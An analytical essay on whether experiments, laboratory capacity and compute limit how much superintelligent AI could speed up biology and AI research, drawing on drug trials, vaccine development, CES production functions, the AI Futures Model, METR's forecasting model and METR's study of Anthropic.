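Combining tests works well for finding a rare success. The binary numbering that lets five experiments untangle 16 variables would also help a chemist find the one compound in 1,000 that kills a bacterium. The chemist makes ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, and adds a compound to a mixture if its number has a 1 in that place. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the successful compound's number are 1. Ten simultaneous tests can replace 1,000, provided that no compound blocks or imitates the effect of another. The method is poorly suited to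 drug trials in patients, because doctors would learn very little from giving a patient 500 drugs at once.

As an example of faster apparatus, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a bacterium engineered to make every drug the AI tests, so that a laboratory has to deliver only one thing. But somebody would first have to get the bacterium to work, and engineering yeast to produce the main ingredient of a single malaria drug reportedly took about 150 person-years.

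Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. They say it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years. The schedule and budget are about right, since the project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. But the rapid mapping happened earlier than they say. Coverage rose from about 10% to over 90% in roughly 15 months, ending in mid-2000, and researchers spent most of the remaining time filling gaps and correcting errors. About 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003. Another team published the missing part in 2022, using machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

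The project sped up because laboratories bought faster machines and could read different parts of the genome at the same time. This is good evidence that people can reduce delays caused by equipment, but much weaker evidence about experiments on growth, disease or ageing, because those experiments have to wait for biological changes and DNA sequencing doesn't.

GPS engineers built a satellite that would work whether or not Einstein's theory was right. NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, had a clock with a correction for relativity that they could turn on from the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use GPS as an example of this approach, mistakenly say that the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The engineers left the correction off for about 20 days and found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the 446.5 that Einstein's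 theory predicted. Then they turned the correction on. Planning for both possibilities let them launch the satellite before they had the answer, but they still needed the test to get it.

Nobody knows how many such methods a superintelligence would find, so it is uncertain how much Amodei's limits would slow it. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Amodei doesn't rule them out, but his estimate for biology depends on how long it would take to get around the bottlenecks.

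### More ideas than laboratories can test

Survey evidence suggests that experiments are already becoming a bigger bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Those who reported saving time with AI saved an average of just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

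Hall's Scientific American article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

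Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that researchers in computational fields can complete the whole cycle on a computer. In physical fields, Gamble writes, checking the output means running the experiment. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

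Extra ideas can be useful even if they add to the backlog. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises its supply of new ones from eight to 20. The backlog will grow by ten a month, but the laboratory can now test the best ten of 20. How much it gains depends on how well it can identify those ten. The survey didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, and about half the scientists said that AI had encouraged them to choose safer projects.

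### A drug that AI helped to design

Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how experiments can limit the benefit of faster design. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company says it typically finds a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, instead of the usual two and a half to four years (Insilico Medicine, 2026). *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that once a candidate is found, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

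Insilico identified the target protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. If AI saved one to three years, it made the whole process only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. The company says it dosed the first patient in its final-stage trial on 9 September 2026. The table shows the remaining steps, with dates from Proffitt.

| Step | Planned time | Main cause of the delay |
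|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites | 26 months | finding patients and hospitals |
| Finish treating the last patients and analyse the results | 13 months | each patient takes the drug for 52 weeks |
| Prepare the application for approval | 3 months | regulation and paperwork |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | 6 months | regulation |

The year of treatment is hard to shorten because the disease usually gets worse slowly. But finding patients takes up more than half of the four years. With four times as many sites, each recruiting at the same rate, enrolment would take about six and a half months and the whole timetable about 28 months instead of 48. Adding the extra sites would require money and organisation rather than a scientific insight.

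In an earlier 12-week trial, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 among those on a placebo. These results were encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the company needs a larger one.

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Suppose half of untreated patients die within a year. If a drug cuts the death rate to 45%, a trial needs about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of showing a clear benefit. If the drug cuts it to 25%, about 110 patients are enough. An AI that found much better drugs could make trials much smaller, though doctors would still have to follow each patient for a year.

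Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical regulation, thinks AI companies underestimate the burden of clinical trials. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), she writes that trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug, and that faster research before the trials won't solve this. She cites Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending fell for decades while scientific tools improved greatly.

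Eroom's law is good evidence that better science doesn't automatically produce more medicines, but regulation is only one possible cause of the decline it describes. Another is that new drugs have to compete with a growing list of effective older ones. Teslo notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work. That supports Amodei's hope that better understanding can reduce the number of failed trials. Teslo replies that any such understanding must come from human data, which trials produce, so slow trials also hold back the AI.

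### Delays set by nature, equipment and rules

The development of Moderna's Covid vaccine had delays of all three kinds. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled the design on 13 January 2020, within three days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. They could do this because years of experiments on related viruses had shown how to stabilise the protein they wanted to use. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, about 11 months after the design was settled, so designing it instantly would have saved at most three days.

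Part of the delay came from nature, because volunteers needed two injections four weeks apart and enough of them had to catch the virus for the researchers to compare the groups. Equipment added about six weeks at the start, while Moderna made the first batch for testing. Rules added time at the end, because regulators asked for about two months of safety data after the second injection. But collecting safety data also produces knowledge, since nobody can deduce all of a new vaccine's side effects.

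A superintelligence can't make an immune system respond sooner to the same injection, but it may find something else to measure. Amodei suggests that the most important step towards slowing human ageing might be a reliable biological marker of it, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait decades to see who lived longer. Researchers would still have to show that the marker predicts lifespan, or it could mislead doctors as the irregular heartbeats did. Records of people whose blood was sampled decades ago might supply much of that evidence.

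Equipment can cause very long delays even when the process being studied is fast. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, although the particle lasts for much less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. They needed a collider powerful enough to produce it, and CERN took about 14 years to build one after approving it in 1994. The delay in Kelly's collider example therefore came from money, engineering and construction. A superintelligence might design a smaller collider or build one faster, but it would need factories and materials.

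Rules can change overnight, but only if the people who make them agree. An AI company employee told Teslo that future AI would be persuasive enough to get that agreement. Teslo is unconvinced, and compares medicine to housing, which remains expensive for political reasons even though builders have known for decades how to build better homes. Fixed delays for permission also slow a fast thinker proportionally more than a slow one. When Luuk added these delays to the simulated digital world, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

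In 2025 American doctors treated a baby known as KJ, who had a rare and often fatal genetic disease, with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. They designed, made and tested it in about six months, and regulators approved its use in a week. Teslo writes that the scientists know how to do the same for other children but can't easily afford it, because manufacturing is expensive, partly because of regulation. An AI that ignored the law could avoid some of those costs and skip the nine months of applications and reviews in rentosertib's timetable. But it would still have to give rentosertib to patients and wait to see whether their lungs stopped getting worse.

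## How forecasts of AI progress account for experiments

Most experiments in AI research are training runs, in which researchers try an idea on a small model and check whether it helps. Many take only hours or days, but every run ties up computer chips, and no company has enough chips to test all its researchers' ideas. Experiment compute is the computing power that an AI company spends on trying out ideas for better AI.

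Forecasters have to judge to what extent faster or better thinking can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. Their answer largely determines whether they expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an ever faster rate without extra hardware.

### A formula for thinking and experiments

Many forecasts borrow a formula that economists use to combine workers and machines, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

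Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of progress, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is experiment compute. All three start at 1, and the halves in the formula give labour and compute equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(L × K), a Cobb–Douglas function.

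Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while experiment compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2. At an elasticity of 1, the factor is √1,000, or about 32. At an elasticity of 2, it is (½√1,000 + ½)², or about 266.

| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
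| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 turns the formula into Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time thinking and half running experiments. At that value, extra thought does not shorten the experiments. At a higher elasticity, extra thought lets researchers manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

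### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released a detailed forecasting model in December 2025. Its AI Futures Model simulates an AI company whose products help with its research. The calculation has five steps, which repeat as the AI improves:

1. **Coding automation.** The AI does more of the company's coding as its effective compute rises. Effective compute is the computing power spent on training the AI, multiplied by the efficiency of its software.
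2. **Experiment throughput.** Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. The model combines them with the formula above.
3. **Research taste.** The model measures taste as the average value of each experiment.
4. **Research effort.** The model multiplies throughput by taste. A company that runs three times as many experiments and learns twice as much from each one has six times the research effort.
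5. **Software progress.** Research effort makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so returns the calculation to the first step.

The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in research taste and so makes human AI researchers unnecessary.

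Software progress follows an equation named after the economist Charles Jones. In a simplified form, it is

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

where S is software efficiency, R is research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves at only half its old rate for the same research effort.

Better taste can offset this. Suppose the company has no extra coders or compute, and β is still 0.5. If taste doubles while software becomes four times as efficient, growth continues at the same rate. If taste triples, growth becomes 1.5 times as fast. If taste rises by 50%, growth slows to three-quarters of its old rate. In general, when each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^τ, progress speeds up if τ is greater than β.

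The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Under forecaster Eli Lifland's December 2025 estimates, it happened in 38% of simulations but not in the middle case, where each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the last. The model therefore allowed for both a takeoff lasting months and one that stalls until the company gets more compute.

The group's earlier model, from the time of *AI 2027*, treated labour as the only input to software progress. The new model adds experiment compute as an input, which pushed back the predicted date of a superhuman coder by about a year. Together with the model's other changes, this moved the middle forecast three to five years later.

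### Measurements and guesses

Several of the model's most important numbers are guesses, or rest on guesses.

| Quantity | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|
| How long a coding task AI can complete | METR's tests |
| Past growth in computing power and staff | estimates from public information |
| How long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete | judgement |
| How easily coding labour replaces experiment compute | judgement |
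| How much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's | AI researchers' own estimates |
| How fast AI's taste improves | how quickly AI passed through the human range on other tasks |

There is little evidence about human research taste. In one small survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Nobody has tested this, and a guess about people may be a poor guide to how much taste an AI could gain beyond the best of them.

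The model also assumed that AI's task lengths would grow faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one number that controls this growth could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight in February 2026. His model keeps the Jones equation but calculates research effort as

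R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute matter. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that people spend all their time on the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, people get through the whole set twice as fast, and if it can do 99%, they get through it 100 times as fast.

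Extra labour has a modest effect in this model, because Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight. If α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, a hundredfold rise in effective labour multiplies research effort by 2.5. Compute contributes more because it grows quickly. Kwa expects it to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which by itself would nearly double research effort every year.

The middle forecast is that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. METR's note calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses", based on other models and asking around. Changing labour's share has little effect on the date, because both inputs are growing fast. The unknowns that affect the date most are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much better AI must become to take over each further share of the work.

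Kwa doesn't give research taste a separate term. He regards its early stages as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores the later stages. His model therefore assumes the sufficiency claim for early taste. The AI Futures Model allows taste and coding to improve at different rates, so it can represent a company that runs mediocre experiments with perfect AI-written code.

### The argument that compute will be a bottleneck

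Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that AI research is an experimental science. Researchers have to test ideas to learn which ones work, and each advance takes more experiments as the easy ideas run out. Once researchers can't make their experiments any more efficient, the sceptics say, a fixed supply of chips will slow progress.

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) describes how Epoch AI quantified this argument. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between workers and equipment in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar and both inputs have equal weight, unlimited researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, equivalent to elasticities of 0.45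 to 0.87 and maximum speed-ups of roughly 2 to 100 times.

Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, doubts that such estimates apply. Economists usually measure the elasticity when the ratio of labour to equipment changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion might change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having workers who think faster or have better ideas. And estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because factories need time to reorganise around a new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

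His strongest reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only as a means of running them. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Better AI would then increase the supply of both labour and experiments.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. A company can run only a few of these, however efficient its software. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. Yet progress in algorithms did not slow, so researchers must have learned a lot from smaller experiments.

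Small tests can mislead, however. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers who could do only small runs might discard it. Davidson accepts that this problem makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

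He also thinks the low ceilings are implausible. Vast numbers of superintelligent researchers could improve every part of the software, design better tests and stop failing ones early, so he doubts their speed-up would stop at tenfold. Someone who expects AI research to depend heavily on trial and error could reasonably reject this judgement.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value would make little difference early in an explosion. By the formula above, though, a thousandfold rise in labour would multiply the pace by 10 if ρ is −0.2 and by 32 if ρ is 0. A 100,000-fold rise would multiply it by 20 and 316 respectively. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

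One reader objected that the formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed number of researchers. The reader imagined today's AI companies with no computer except a man with an abacus. With a low elasticity, the formula would predict that modern chips could speed up their research only about fourfold, which is absurd. A forecaster therefore can't choose an elasticity without also deciding how scarce each input is today.

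### Estimates from AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly in *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* (2025). They used figures on staff, wages and computing power from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. The elasticity is 2 if companies respond to a halving of compute's relative price by using four times as much compute per researcher, and 0 if they don't change the mix.

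Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at about 2.6 when they counted raw compute, but at about zero when they counted how many experiments of the largest current size the compute could support. These contradictory estimates use data from the same companies and differ only in what counts as an experiment. Under the formula with equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour would multiply the pace of research by about 330 if the elasticity is 2.6, but would not change it if the elasticity is zero.

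The data can't show which version is right, because they cover only a few companies over a few years and outsiders have to estimate numbers that the companies keep private. The method also assumes that each company has chosen the most cost-effective mix of people and chips. This assumption fails if a company could not buy all the chips it wanted, or if it hired better researchers each year at higher wages.

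The elasticity also affects how much a policy of limiting compute would slow research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of an AI company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute this way, so the cap would cut the compute for improving capabilities by about three-quarters. With 1,000 times today's labour, this cut would reduce the pace of research by 75% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by half at 1, but by only about 3% at 2.

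### METR's study of Anthropic

In late 2026, forecasters got their first detailed outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up a leading company's research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

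The evidence has important gaps. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The index covers well-specified tasks, on which AI has generally advanced fastest. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how METR arrived at the 80%.

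Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in research labour. Models improve through both better software and more training compute. For example, if software normally supplies 60% of the improvement, it must advance about 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity is 1, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, so Cotra's range of two to three times for software becomes four to nine times for labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas have become harder to find during the acceleration.

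Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are often too high. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain from one model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times. Controlled trials should give better figures, but they have become hard to run. In February 2026, METR called the data from its latest trial unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI.

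Anthropic may also have been running more experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute excludes most of the compute the company uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling its pace would require about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, or twice as much of both. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once extra experiment compute is included.

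If Tadepalli is right, experiments are an important part of the explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. If METR's 80% figure is right and experiment compute grew no faster than usual, labour substitutes for experiments quite well. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, extra labour could never more than double the rate of software progress. Choosing between these explanations would require figures on Anthropic's experiment compute, which the company has not published.

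### The forecasts of November 2026

The METR study led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2031. By August 2026 he thought there was a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every member of the team predicts that one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

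Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. In the median remaining simulation, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, because this excludes many that reach 1.7 by November through faster growth. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, staff reports and how much work Anthropic has automated give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

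These methods are not fully independent, because several depend on data from Anthropic. Extrapolating research taste also assumes that it will keep improving at the recent rate, but the newest models' scores on TASTE, the test of research judgement, show no sign of this. A model that assigned a probability of less than one in 25 to its own starting point may also have the wrong structure. If so, selecting its best-fitting simulations wouldn't correct the mistake.

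Other forecasters responded more cautiously. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) had used earlier trends to simulate software progress with fixed compute and human labour, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The main uncertainty was how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

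The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will produce an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over any task people can specify, leaving them the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. He notes that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver new features only moderately faster. In the AI Futures Model's terms, he expects some of the work never to be fully automated, so people would continue to limit the pace.

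### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released in December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Public estimates had typically been higher. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" leaves room for a few larger models.

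These figures make it more plausible that progress could continue without much larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may speed up even without such runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

The research behind a small final training run can still need a lot of compute. A company with a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days and use the chips for experiments and customers for the rest of the year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research computing budget on work other than the final training of released models. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

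Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This loss is the logarithmic score of a language model that has so far learned only to predict text, and lower is better. It doesn't account for later training with rewards, so a forecast based on loss alone would track improvements in prediction but could miss changes in how well models plan or choose experiments.

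### From data centres to laboratories

All these models forecast AI research, and the AI Futures Project says its translation from AI research to other abilities is very rough. Its definition of superintelligence requires an AI's lead over the best people to be twice their lead over the median professional, on nearly all cognitive tasks. Its model has no term for growing cells, building prototypes or treating patients. Its milestone for an AI that outperforms top experts concerns remote work, which excludes laboratory bench work.

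AI research differs from laboratory science in two ways that make the models hard to transfer. First, better software reduces the compute that AI experiments need, which is the basis of Davidson's strongest reply to the sceptics. A more efficient algorithm may let a company run twice as many training experiments on the same chips, but it doesn't speed up ageing in a mouse study.

The supply of compute has also grown much faster than the supply of laboratories. In Kwa's model, with ζ at 0.7, compute growing 2.6-fold a year raises research effort by 95% a year. If laboratory capacity growing 5% a year took the place of compute, it would raise research effort by only about 3.5% a year. A superintelligence might build laboratories much faster than people do, but a forecast would then have to include construction, equipment and supplies. The December 2025 model left out even the automation of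 chip design and manufacture, although Lifland expected it to speed up the later stages.

### How the forecast depends on what discovery needs

The formula can show how much the result depends on whether choosing good experiments is part of prediction and planning, a separate capacity or a matter of access. The table assumes that AI supplies 1,000 times as much labour for designing and running experiments, while the supply of chips or laboratories stays fixed. It uses an elasticity of 0.87, the AI Futures Model's middle estimate, except where access is the main obstacle. Better taste in choosing experiments multiplies the value of each one by six, a figure taken from the survey of AI researchers. These results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

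| What discovery needs | Gain in experiments | Gain in taste | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only prediction and planning, so taste improves along with coding | 13 | 6 | about 80 |
| A further capacity that AI doesn't gain, so taste stays the same | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Access to the world, with an elasticity of 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

If prediction and planning are enough, the gap between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher should be short, because whatever makes an AI better at planning code also makes it better at planning research. Kwa's treatment of taste and the forecasts for 2027 both fit this view. Ideas would still get harder to find, so the speed-up in research might not last, but it would be very large at first.

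If taste is a further capacity, companies could automate all their coding and still depend on people to decide what to test. Each additional AI programmer would add less than the last. Progress would still be much faster than it is today, but a Superhuman AI Researcher might not arrive until companies had a new training method, or enough records of successful and failed research for a model to learn from. Reed's argument that skills need practice also suggests a delay, although companies that run thousands of AI experiments a day can give their models a lot of practice at AI research.

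If access to experimental resources is the main obstacle, how much AI could speed up research depends on the field. An AI company already owns the chips it uses for experiments, so its research could speed up a great deal before it ran short of them. In other fields, the same AI would have to wait for instruments, materials and living things. Better taste in choosing experiments would matter most there, because experiments are scarce. In the table, better taste accounts for three times as much of the gain as the extra labour does.

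A single date for superintelligence can obscure the gap between the system's arrival and its results. Someone who accepts both the AI Futures Project's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 and Amodei's guess that a century of progress in biology would then take five to ten years should expect a machine that outthinks every biologist to arrive years before most of the cures it helps develop.
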